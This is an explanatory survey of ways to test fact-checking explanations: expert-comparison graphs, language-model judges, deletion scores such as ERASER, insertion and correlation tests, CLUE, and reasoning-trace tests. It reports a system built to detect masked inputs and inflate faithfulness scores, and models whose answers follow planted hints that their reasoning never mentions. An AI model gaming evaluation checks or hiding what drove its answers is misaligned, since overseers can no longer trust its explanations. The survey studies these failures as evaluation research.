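An explanation can cite its sources accurately and still give different reasons from those of an expert. *Beyond Verdicts* measures this with 84 claims from MISSCIPLUS, a dataset of false health claims that misrepresent real studies. An expert review from the website HealthFeedback explains what is wrong with each claim. The comparison works as follows:

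1. A model receives the claim and the full study, and returns a verdict with an explanation. Only explanations that accompany the correct verdict, "incorrect", go further.
2. GPT-5 turns the model's explanation and the expert's into graphs by copying out phrases. A graph links the claim to the study's context, its findings, a premise that shows the mismatch, and one of nine labels for the type of fallacy.
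3. The researchers split each graph into units, one for each fallacy.
4. A model's unit matches an expert's if the fallacy is the same and three judge models find the texts similar enough, with a score of at least 3 out of 5.
5. Units without a match can still be valid. One of the researchers checks whether the study supports them, using questions that GPT-5 generates. The judge models then decide whether they are relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

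For a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, the expert named only a hasty generalisation (drawing a broad conclusion from too little evidence). The model named the same fallacy and also said that the claim left out relevant evidence. This extra unit had no match in the expert's explanation but passed the later checks.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" verdicts, average of three runs | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
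| Claims where the reasoning matched the expert's | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Units that matched | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Units accepted as matching or otherwise valid | 81.6% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

The claim-level figures are shares of all 84 claims, so Claude's figure is low partly because it often gave the wrong verdict. Still, a score based only on resemblance to the expert's reasoning would reject most of the reasoning that the other checks accepted. For GPT-5, 12.0% of the units were grounded but not fully sufficient, and 6.3% weren't grounded.

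The acceptance rates deserve less confidence than the match rates. The tested models, GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7, were also the judges, so each helped to score its own explanations. When judging relevance and sufficiency, they were instructed to assume that every part of the graph was valid. One researcher did all the grounding checks, knew which model had written each explanation, and rechecked only the failures. This recheck raised the grounded share of Qwen3-32B's units from 49.6% to 81.1%.

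### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model to grade explanations, but in the earlier test of debating models, GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly full marks to explanations in which people found errors. Tests from 2025 and 2026 had more mixed results.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as agreement. Suppose a judge model and a person each approve 80% of explanations. They would agree on 68% of them by chance ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), so a judge that agrees with the person 85% of the time is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

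$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53$$

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on general benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, the best known of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because the raw agreement figure leaves out answers that people rated equal.

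A judge's rank on one task was also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge can recognise objectively correct answers. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs but clearly favoured an answer because of its position, a bias that repeating a run would not reveal. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 models, contrary to earlier research.

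Models used as judges may also favour their own writing. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites research in which models overrated their own answers and those of related models. This is a reason to distrust the acceptance rates in *Beyond Verdicts*, although using three judges limits the influence of any one.

Judge models did poorly in two studies of legal explanations, which resemble fact-checking explanations because the reasons have to fit a text. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models broadly agreed on which set-up was best, but their scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human raters were usually within a point of each other on a five-point scale but seldom gave the same score, so no judge model could have matched them closely. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction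 Techniques* (2026) compared judge models with one expert on 30 documents. Agreement was fair at best, and the sample was too small for even that result to be reliable.

The best recent result comes from fact-checking itself. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) rated explanations for 60 claims before looking at the scores from two judge models. Shah's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with DeepSeek R1's scores and 0.88 with GPT-4.1's. But Shah was the only human rater, and the sample mixed four languages in which the quality of the explanations differed widely. A judge model could get a high correlation from those large differences alone, even if it couldn't reliably rank explanations of similar quality.

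Shah also altered details in the evidence sentences most similar to each claim. With the heavier of two levels of editing, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on English claims fell from 80% to 17%, while the average score DeepSeek gave its explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that automatic judges underestimate the damage, but at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The judges received the altered evidence and assessed how well the model used it. If someone changes "May 1934" to "May 1932" and the model returns "supported" because of that sentence, the verdict is wrong but the explanation is still grounded in the text it was given. Three of the judges' five criteria were also forms of bias, which altered dates and figures would hardly affect.

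### Why none of these scores tests faithfulness

ROUGE and BERTScore compare the explanation with a human text. The coherence measures use the explanation, the claim and its label, and citation recovery also uses the evidence. A judge model can be given all of these. None of the scores uses the verification model as an input, so none can distinguish models A and B from the earlier example when they write the same explanation.

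Resemblance to a journalist's text is therefore evidence of plausibility, and so is a judge's approval, though that evidence is only indirect when the judge is a model. Restored citations and the checks against the study in *Beyond Verdicts* are evidence of grounding. GPT-5 extracts the reasoning graphs from the finished explanations, so they show how the text argues, which may not be how the model reached its verdict. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the researchers supplied the verdict, so the explanations couldn't reflect the model's reasons for reaching one.

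*Beyond Verdicts* also tested the models without giving them a study, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. They returned "incorrect" more often in this condition. GPT-5's share rose from 74.6% to 84.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 44.6% to 76.6%. The two conditions used different prompts, and a model that calls every claim false would get a perfect score on this dataset. Still, the models could often reach the expected verdict without the study that their explanations discuss. They may have used the study when they had it, but only a test on the models themselves could show that.

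## Deletion tests on the evidence a model cites

The most direct test of the model itself is to delete the evidence it cites, run it again and measure how much its verdict changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this test into a standard pair of scores. Its benchmark covers seven datasets, including the two-label version of FEVER that Glockner and colleagues used.

Let $x$ be the full input, $\hat{y}$ the verdict the model returns for it, $r$ the evidence it cites and $x \setminus r$ the input without that evidence. The two scores are differences in the probability of the original verdict:

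$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence without the cited evidence. Sufficiency also measures a loss of confidence, despite its name, so a value near zero is good. A negative value of either score means the model became more confident after the deletion.

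### The bridge with numbers

Every row below uses the same claim, that the Tarnholt Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. The probabilities are invented. As before, model A compares dates, while model B returns "refuted" for any claim that ends in a year. In two rows, the evidence includes a fourth sentence, "The first cars crossed the Tarnholt Bridge in May 1934."

| Model and evidence | Cited | $p$ with everything | $p$ without the cited text | $p$ with only the cited text | Compr. | Suff. |
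|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, three sentences | 2 (opened in May 1934) | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| A, three sentences | 3 (daily traffic) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| A, four sentences | 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| A, four sentences | 2 and 4 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| B, three sentences | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two rows show the expected results. In the third, deleting sentence 2 changes almost nothing, because sentence 4 refutes the claim just as well. The low score is correct as a measure of whether the model cited everything that could have led it to the verdict, but it doesn't show that model A ignored sentence 2.

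Model B ignores the evidence, and its comprehensiveness is about as low as model A's. Its sufficiency is perfect because nothing in the evidence could change its verdict, so keeping only the sentence about May 1934 leaves the verdict the same. Telling the two models apart requires deleting sentences 2 and 4 together. Model A then drops to 0.30, while model B stays at 0.90.

### The first scores on FEVER

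Many explanation methods score every token instead of citing a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep only the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They compared three such methods on one BERT-based model. The first uses attention weights, the numbers that control how much the model draws on each token. The second uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token. The third, LIME, repeatedly deletes random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output.

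| Method, on FEVER | Agreement with human marking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random scores | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Agreement here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every token that people marked ranks above every token they didn't. Attention was no better than random scores on any of the three measures, apart from a negligible gain in comprehensiveness. LIME did best on all three, but it has an advantage in the deletion test because it also derives its scores from deletions.

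The random row also shows that this model needed little evidence. Keeping a random selection of at most half the tokens lowered its probability by only 0.122 on average.

### Papers that reverse the scale

Later papers changed the definition of sufficiency without changing its name. The first row of the bridge table would give these values:

| Source | How it defines sufficiency | Value for the bridge | Good values are |
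|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Loss of probability | 0.03 | Low |
| Hsia and colleagues | The same, with the sign reversed | −0.03 | High |
| *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* | Share of the possible loss that the cited text prevents | about 0.95 | High |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Share of verdicts that stay the same | 1 (unchanged) | High |

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of the score so that higher is better. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also rescales the score to between 0 and 1, using a blank input as the baseline. If model A gives "refuted" a probability of 0.30 with the claim and no evidence, the possible loss is $0.94 - 0.30 = 0.64$. The actual loss is 0.03, so the score is $1 - 0.03/0.64 \approx 0.95$.

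*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the language of explanations, defines comprehensiveness as the share of verdicts that change when the cited words are masked. Counting label changes instead of measuring probabilities works for models that return no probabilities, but it is coarse. With two labels, a fall in the original verdict's probability from 0.94 to 0.55 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full change.

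A sufficiency of 0.6 is therefore a poor result in ERASER and a fairly good one under Banerjee and colleagues' definition. Readers have to check which formula each paper uses before comparing scores.

### When language models pick out the words themselves

A chatbot can list the words that led to its answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tested such lists on two tasks, neither of them fact verification. Models classified film reviews as positive or negative, in English and in Danish and Italian translations, and looked for signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime, in news articles. The models were Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all since superseded.

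Each model classified a text and, if it was right, was prompted again for the words that supported its answer. Brandl and Eberle compared these words with those marked by human annotators. They also compared both sets with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the answer's score back through the network and gives each input token a share of it.

On the English reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately with people (kappa between 0.53 and 0.60). Mixtral's kappa was 0.32 to 0.35. The LRP words agreed slightly with people's at best. On the articles, agreement between models and people ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the type of abuse, and agreement for the LRP words was again near zero.

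Brandl and Eberle then masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The words chosen by people, by the models and by LRP had broadly similar effects. The models' own lists were much more plausible than LRP's but about as faithful. Brandl and Eberle take this as a sign that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the human highlights did as well as the others even though the annotators knew nothing about the models. The test may only show that some words in a review, such as "funny" or "dull", matter to anyone who judges it. The study also left out wrong answers, where a faithful explanation should differ most from a human one. LRP was at a disadvantage too, because it often gave the most weight to words in the task instructions, which the study did not mask.

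### Scoring whole pieces of evidence

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, applied deletion to fact verification and removed whole sentences, table cells or question-answer pairs instead of words. They keep the claim fixed, run the verifier on many subsets of the evidence, and approximate its output as a sum:

$$\text{prediction} \approx \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi(s_i)$$

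Here $\phi(s_i)$ is the contribution of evidence piece $s_i$, and the intercept $\phi_0$ is whatever the pieces don't account for. The contributions are estimated with LIME and SHAP, a method from game theory that averages the difference a piece makes when added to different combinations of the others.

This averaging helps with the two sentences that each refute the bridge claim. With sentences 1 and 3 kept in place, adding sentence 2 raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.94, a gain of 0.64. If sentence 4 is already there too, adding sentence 2 raises it only from 0.92 to 0.96. The average gain is 0.34 for sentence 2 and, calculated the same way, 0.32 for sentence 4. Both therefore get credit, whereas deleting either one alone made it look unimportant.

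Bussotti and colleagues added irrelevant material to the evidence in four datasets and tested whether an explanation could distinguish the useful pieces from the additions. For LIME and SHAP, they called a piece useful if its contribution exceeded a threshold set using 100 training claims. They studied five verifiers. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, returns only a verdict. GFCE, based on the joint model from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, has a built-in explainer that labels each piece. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the useful evidence when prompted.

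An earlier version of the study, in a thesis by Bussotti Pitollet (2024), *Improving Trust in Fact-Checking Systems with Synthetic Training Data and Explanations*, gives F1 scores for finding the useful evidence:

| Dataset | GFCE: own explainer | GFCE: SHAP / LIME | Llama: own selection | Llama: SHAP / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS, two labels | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
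| FEVEROUS, three labels | 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.26 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| FM2 (claims from an online game) | 0.32 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| AVeriTeC (real claims, web evidence) | 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.54 |

Both versions report that the outside methods beat GFCE's own explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons, which also cover accuracy and noise detection. According to the thesis's figures, that count uses the better result from SHAP and LIME in each comparison. Llama's own selections, however, beat both methods at finding useful evidence on every dataset. SHAP and LIME had only 100 runs per claim on Llama, against 500 on the smaller models, because each run takes a lot of computation. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude also selected evidence well, but Bussotti and colleagues didn't run SHAP or LIME on them because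 each explanation would take hundreds of paid calls.

This comparison uses human labels for the evidence as reference answers, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such answers applies. GFCE, for example, was 48% accurate on the two-label version of FEVEROUS and had an F1 of 0.03 on supported claims, so it returned "refuted" almost regardless of the evidence. It isn't clear what a good explanation of that verifier would have in common with the human labels. Bussotti and colleagues similarly note that the evidence the language models select doesn't establish what drove the verdict.

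### Masked text is unlike the training data

A passage with half its words masked is unlike the model's training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate the problem with a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask, which the model was never trained to handle, so its output and the resulting deletion score depend largely on its random starting parameters and training settings. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found signs of this instability on FEVER, where sufficiency scores for human-marked evidence kept fluctuating from one round of training to the next after accuracy had settled.

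Hase and colleagues address this by training the model on masked text as well. Each training example gets a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, including FEVER. The method requires control over training, so it can't be used on a finished commercial model. In fact verification, it could also teach the model to predict labels without the evidence, because a copy of the bridge example would still be labeled "refuted" even if the masking removed "May 1934".

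Other researchers train a new model on text with the evidence deleted, or use a separate model just for scoring. Both methods avoid testing a model on text unlike its training data, but the scores then describe a different model from the one that gave the verdict.

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can greatly inflate its scores by treating masked text differently. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was complete, contained only the cited words or lacked them. Their program returned the original model's output for complete inputs and whatever probability would give the best score for the other two. On FEVER, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.09 to 0.91, while the model's F1 score on the task fell only from 90.7 to 90.0. Comprehensiveness also reached 0.91 when the cited words were chosen at random.

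The result is a reason to distrust high scores from models rewarded in training for passing deletion tests. A fact-checking system like this one has to be built deliberately, but such training might teach a model a milder version of the same trick.

Deleting whole sentences, as Bussotti and colleagues do, reduces the problem because the remaining sentences are still ordinary text. But it makes the test less detailed, since the test can show that a sentence mattered but not whether the date in it did.

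### Longer citations score better

A model that cites all the evidence gets the best possible sufficiency score, because keeping only the cited evidence leaves the input unchanged. It will usually get high comprehensiveness too, because deleting the cited evidence leaves none. In the bridge example, citing all three sentences would score 0.64 for comprehensiveness and 0.00 for sufficiency, slightly better than citing only the sentence that matters.

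ERASER controls for explanation length by using fixed percentages of tokens, which works for methods that rank every token. Hase and colleagues also compare explanations of equal length. A language model that lists a few phrases doesn't rank the tokens, so its explanation can't be cut to a fixed percentage in the same way. Brandl and Eberle found that, without a limit, models returned about 80% of the words in a review, while people had marked about 30%. They therefore told each model to return no more words than people had marked. Mistral exceeded the limit about a third of the time, and Mixtral chose only about half as many words as people did. They set no limit for the news articles, and for one type of abuse Llama 3.1 selected 23% of the text, while people selected 5%.

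Prompts alone therefore don't equalise length. A better control is to delete as many random words as each explanation cites, and report how much more the model's prediction changes when the cited words are deleted instead. Brandl and Eberle included a random baseline, but matched it to the length of the human highlights.

### Verdicts that need no evidence

If a model answers from memory or from the claim's wording, low comprehensiveness correctly shows that it didn't need the evidence it cited, but the sufficiency score is misleading, as it was for model B. The control is again to run the model on the claim alone. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* calls the resulting change in output the "null difference" and rescales both scores by it. Model A's null difference is 0.64, so its comprehensiveness of 0.64 becomes 1. Model B's is zero, so its scores can't be divided by it, but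 the zero shows that no citation of evidence could explain this verdict.

The intercept in Bussotti and colleagues' sum gives similar information. When RoBERTa returned "refuted" on the two-label version of FEVEROUS, most of the prediction came from useful evidence. When it returned "supported", only the intercept was typically far from zero. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the model may answer "supported" whenever it finds nothing to refute the claim. If so, any sentence it displayed in support would not be the reason for its verdict. They add that the intercept also reflects the model's default tendencies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claim's wording. On AVeriTeC, the intercept dominated RoBERTa's predictions for every label, although RoBERTa had the highest verdict accuracy of the three verifiers in the thesis, at 79%.

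## Tests of whether written explanations report what moved the model

Researchers test written explanations by changing the input or the reasoning trace and checking whether the explanation accounts for how the model responds. They can't just delete the cited evidence, as they do with highlighted phrases, because a written justification doesn't identify a fixed set of words to delete. They have run most tests of written explanations on tasks other than fact verification.

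| Test | What researchers change | What counts against the explanation | Tasks in the studies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add a word to the input | The prediction changes and the explanation omits the word | Inference, common sense |
| Reconstruction | Replace the input with the reasons in the explanation | The prediction changes | Inference, common sense |
| Correlation | Add many words, one at a time | Words with large effects get no more mentions than others | Inference, common sense, fact verification |
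| Trace corruption | Cut the reasoning trace or put errors in it | The answer stays the same | Mostly general reasoning |
| Planted hints | Add a clue that points to one answer | The answer follows the clue and the trace omits it | Mostly exam and reasoning questions |

Inference is more like fact verification than the other tasks are. A model receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, much as a verifier compares evidence with a claim.

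### Adding a word that changes the prediction

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add a word or short phrase to the input and look for cases where the prediction changes. If $W$ is the set of inserted words and $\hat{e}'$ is the explanation of the new prediction, the explanation fails when it mentions none of them:

$$W \cap \hat{e}' = \emptyset$$

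One of their examples pairs a description of a man in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral", since the description doesn't give the man's height. When the statement was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted "contradiction", and its explanation was that a man is not a tall person. The explanation didn't mention the colour, which was the only thing that had changed.

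Atanasova and colleagues searched for such words in two ways. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they also trained a language model to propose words pointing towards a different label. They tested four kinds of models that write explanations, all built on T5, a language model that predates ChatGPT.

Using both searches, Atanasova and colleagues found an inserted word that changed the prediction but that the explanation didn't mention for 31% to 37% of the inference examples and 49% to 59% of a set of common-sense questions. They stress that these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. An example counts if any one of many insertions exposes a failure, so a longer search could raise the percentage.

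The inserted word may also act indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that named that part would then be at least partly right. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is rare but leave the question to future work.

They also suggest that a search that finds few failures could be evidence of faithfulness, but it wouldn't be for a model like B, which returns "refuted" for any claim that ends in a year. Putting "famous" before "Tarnholt Bridge" leaves 1932 at the end of the claim, so the verdict doesn't change and there is no new explanation to check. The search would find no failures, even though model B gives false reasons every time.

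*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same test with 20 insertions per example. A GPT model writes the insertions, which should avoid some of the odd sentences that random words produce.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test in the 2023 paper uses the explanation as a new input. If the stated reasons were enough for the prediction, the model should make the same prediction from them alone.

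For instance, a model predicted that people talking outside a building might or might not be "having a chat before going into the work building". Its explanation was that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. Atanasova and colleagues turned this explanation into two sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model then predicted that the first entails the second, which contradicts the explanation it had given for its original prediction.

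Turning an explanation into an input requires rules written for each dataset. On the inference data, the rules worked for 39% to 45% of examples, and roughly a fifth of those examples failed the test. On a task of picking the sentence that violates common sense, the rules worked for every example, and between 23% and 40% of examples failed.

For the bridge, the reconstructed evidence would be "The bridge opened in May 1934", and the claim would still end in "1932". Models A and B would both return "refuted" again. The test therefore has the same weakness as sufficiency in the deletion tests.

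### Weighing each mention by its effect

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two flaws in the insertion test. An explanation that repeats the whole input can never fail the test, because it mentions every inserted word. The test also counts only changes in the top label, which is as coarse a measure here as in the deletion tests.

Their version measures the total shift in the probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the labels before and after the insertion, the total variation distance is

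$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that mentions are unrelated to the word's effect. Explanations that repeat the whole input no longer score well.

In one example, the statement is that some horses are scrawny, and the text says only that they are pulling a carriage. Adding "joyous" before "horses" changed the model's prediction from 75% "neutral" to 94% "contradiction", a distance of 0.70. The model's explanation was that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. The argument is poor, but the explanation includes the word that changed the prediction, so it counts in the model's favour.

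The two scores can rank the same explanations very differently. These results are for Llama 2 70B, now several generations old, which gave its answer first and then explained it:

| Task | Share that fail the insertion test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Sentences that violate common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

Explanations for the common-sense questions score best on the old test and worst on the new one. They tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words influenced the model.

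Siegel and colleagues also had the models write the explanation before the answer, which did not reliably make the explanation more faithful. For all three sizes of Llama 2, the correlation fell on the inference task and rose on the sentences that violate common sense.

The test still works by matching words, so it misses synonyms and gives full credit to an explanation that mentions the right word in a senseless way.

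### CLUE and the reasons for uncertainty

Sun, Warren and colleagues brought the correlational test to fact verification in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). Their system, CLUE, explains why a model is unsure of its verdict. Suppose one source says that the Tarnholt Bridge opened in May 1934 and another says 1932. An ordinary justification supports one date, while CLUE is meant to point out that the sources disagree.

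CLUE works in three stages.

1. It measures uncertainty. The model assigns a probability to each of three labels (supports, refutes and neutral), and CLUE calculates their entropy, $u(X) = -\sum_y P(y \mid X)\log P(y \mid X)$. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, and about 1.10 when the three are equally likely.
2. It looks for related spans in the claim and the two pieces of evidence, taking two of these texts at a time. From the model's final layer, it takes the attention head (one of many components that control how much each token draws on the others) that matters most to the answer. A clustering algorithm groups tokens with strong attention between them, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. GPT-4o then labels each pair of spans as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
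3. It has the model write its verdict and then an explanation based on the three highest-scoring pairs.

The third stage comes in two versions. CLUE-Span lists the pairs and their labels in the prompt and tells the model to discuss them. CLUE-Span+Steering uses the same prompt but also changes the model's attention as the model writes. It multiplies the attention on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01 in 100 attention heads, then rescales the weights. Sun and colleagues chose these heads by switching heads off one at a time on 300 examples and keeping those whose removal changed the uncertainty most.

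Both versions need access to the model's internals, so they can't explain a commercial model that is available only through a paid interface.

### Entropy-CCT and its results

To test the explanations, Sun and colleagues replaced the shift in probabilities with the change in entropy, $\Delta u = |u(X) - u(X')|$, where $X'$ is the input with a word inserted. Let $m$ mark the insertions that the explanation mentions and $\neg m$ those it omits. The score, Entropy-CCT, is

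$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{m} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\neg m}}{s_{\Delta u}}\sqrt{\frac{n_m\, n_{\neg m}}{(n_m + n_{\neg m})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages, $s_{\Delta u}$ is the standard deviation over all insertions, and $n_m$ and $n_{\neg m}$ count the insertions in each group. A positive score means the explanations tend to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most.

Entropy-CCT is a poor measure of changes in the verdict. Suppose an inserted word moves the model from 90% "refutes" to 90% "supports", with 5% on each of the other labels. The total variation distance is 0.85, but the entropy is unchanged, so Entropy-CCT would record the word as having no effect.

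Sun and colleagues used 600 claims from each of two datasets, with two pieces of evidence per claim and 12 insertions. HealthVer pairs health claims with short extracts from scientific abstracts. DRUID (Hagström and colleagues, 2024) is closer to everyday fact-checking, with evidence from a variety of websites, often longer news articles. In the baseline, Sun and colleagues prompted the model to find the influential spans itself.

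| Dataset and model | Ordinary prompt | CLUE-Span | CLUE-Span+Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Ordinary prompting scored below zero in all six settings, which means its explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that had little effect on the model's uncertainty. CLUE's explanations were more likely to mention words that had a larger effect, and steering improved the scores in every setting.

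But even the best score, 0.102, is low. Its square is about 0.01, so whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in the effects. If half the inserted words had a large effect and half a small one, and the explanations mentioned half of all the words, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that they mentioned 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others. A reader who took a mention as a sign of influence would then be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

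Four of the six scores with steering were statistically significant at the 1% level. The test treats all 7,200 insertions per dataset as independent, although each claim contributed 12 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty.

Ordinary prompting doesn't score below zero in every setup either. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 three pieces of HealthVer evidence instead of two, ordinary prompting scored 0.08 and steering 0.13. With a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 and two pieces of evidence, ordinary prompting scored 0.12 and steering 0.18. Changing the model raised the HealthVer score by more than adding CLUE to Qwen2.5 did.

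Some of CLUE's errors begin with the spans. Sun and colleagues examined 150 pairs and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 of the pairs, and 13 of those mislabelled pairs appeared in the explanations.

### A small trade-off with plausibility

Twelve people ranked the three kinds of explanation for 40 claims. Two of the three came from CLUE, so random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time. Sun and colleagues report that a CLUE explanation came first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion. On overall quality, the figure was 67.8%, almost exactly chance. The preference for CLUE was clearer on helpfulness (73%) and lack of redundancy (76%).

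Sun and colleagues also describe a mild trade-off between the two versions, with steering more faithful and CLUE-Span more plausible. The mean ranks for overall quality were 1.925 for steering and 1.908 for CLUE-Span, where lower is better. That gap of 0.017, from 12 judges who seldom agreed, is too small to establish a trade-off. Steering ranked better for helpfulness, coverage and lack of redundancy, and on DRUID it also ranked better for overall quality.

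### Cutting and corrupting reasoning traces

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so researchers can edit it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in 2023, which *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* describes:

- Cut the trace short and ask for the answer.
- Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there.
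- Reword the beginning and let the model continue.
- Replace the whole trace with dots.

If the model gives the same answer after its reasoning trace is cut short, altered to include a mistake, or replaced with dots, the trace counts as unfaithful, because the model apparently didn't need it. Rewording a faithful trace, however, should leave the answer unchanged.

In fact verification, an unchanged verdict is hard to interpret. Suppose someone edits a trace about the bridge to say that sentence 2 puts the opening in May 1932, and the model still returns "refuted". The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake using sentence 2, which is still in the prompt. The same paper raises a similar problem with the original experiments, in which reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. The models could often answer from the question alone.

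*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when information passes through it from the prompt to the answer, with no direct route around it. A verifier with short evidence always has a direct route from prompt to answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier work found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. By that reasoning, a trace for the bridge claim is less likely to be faithful than one for a claim that requires combining several table cells.

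These tests also measure something different from the insertion test. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether the answer depends on the text from whether the text describes what influenced the answer. A model could depend on its trace but use words in ways that mislead a human reader.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests individual reasoning steps by corrupting one, removing everything after it and tracking how the model's internal states change. Its tasks cover syntax, logic and arithmetic.

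### Planting a hint

The other common test on traces adds a hint to the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues suggested an answer in the prompt, or arranged its examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted answer, but their reasoning didn't mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

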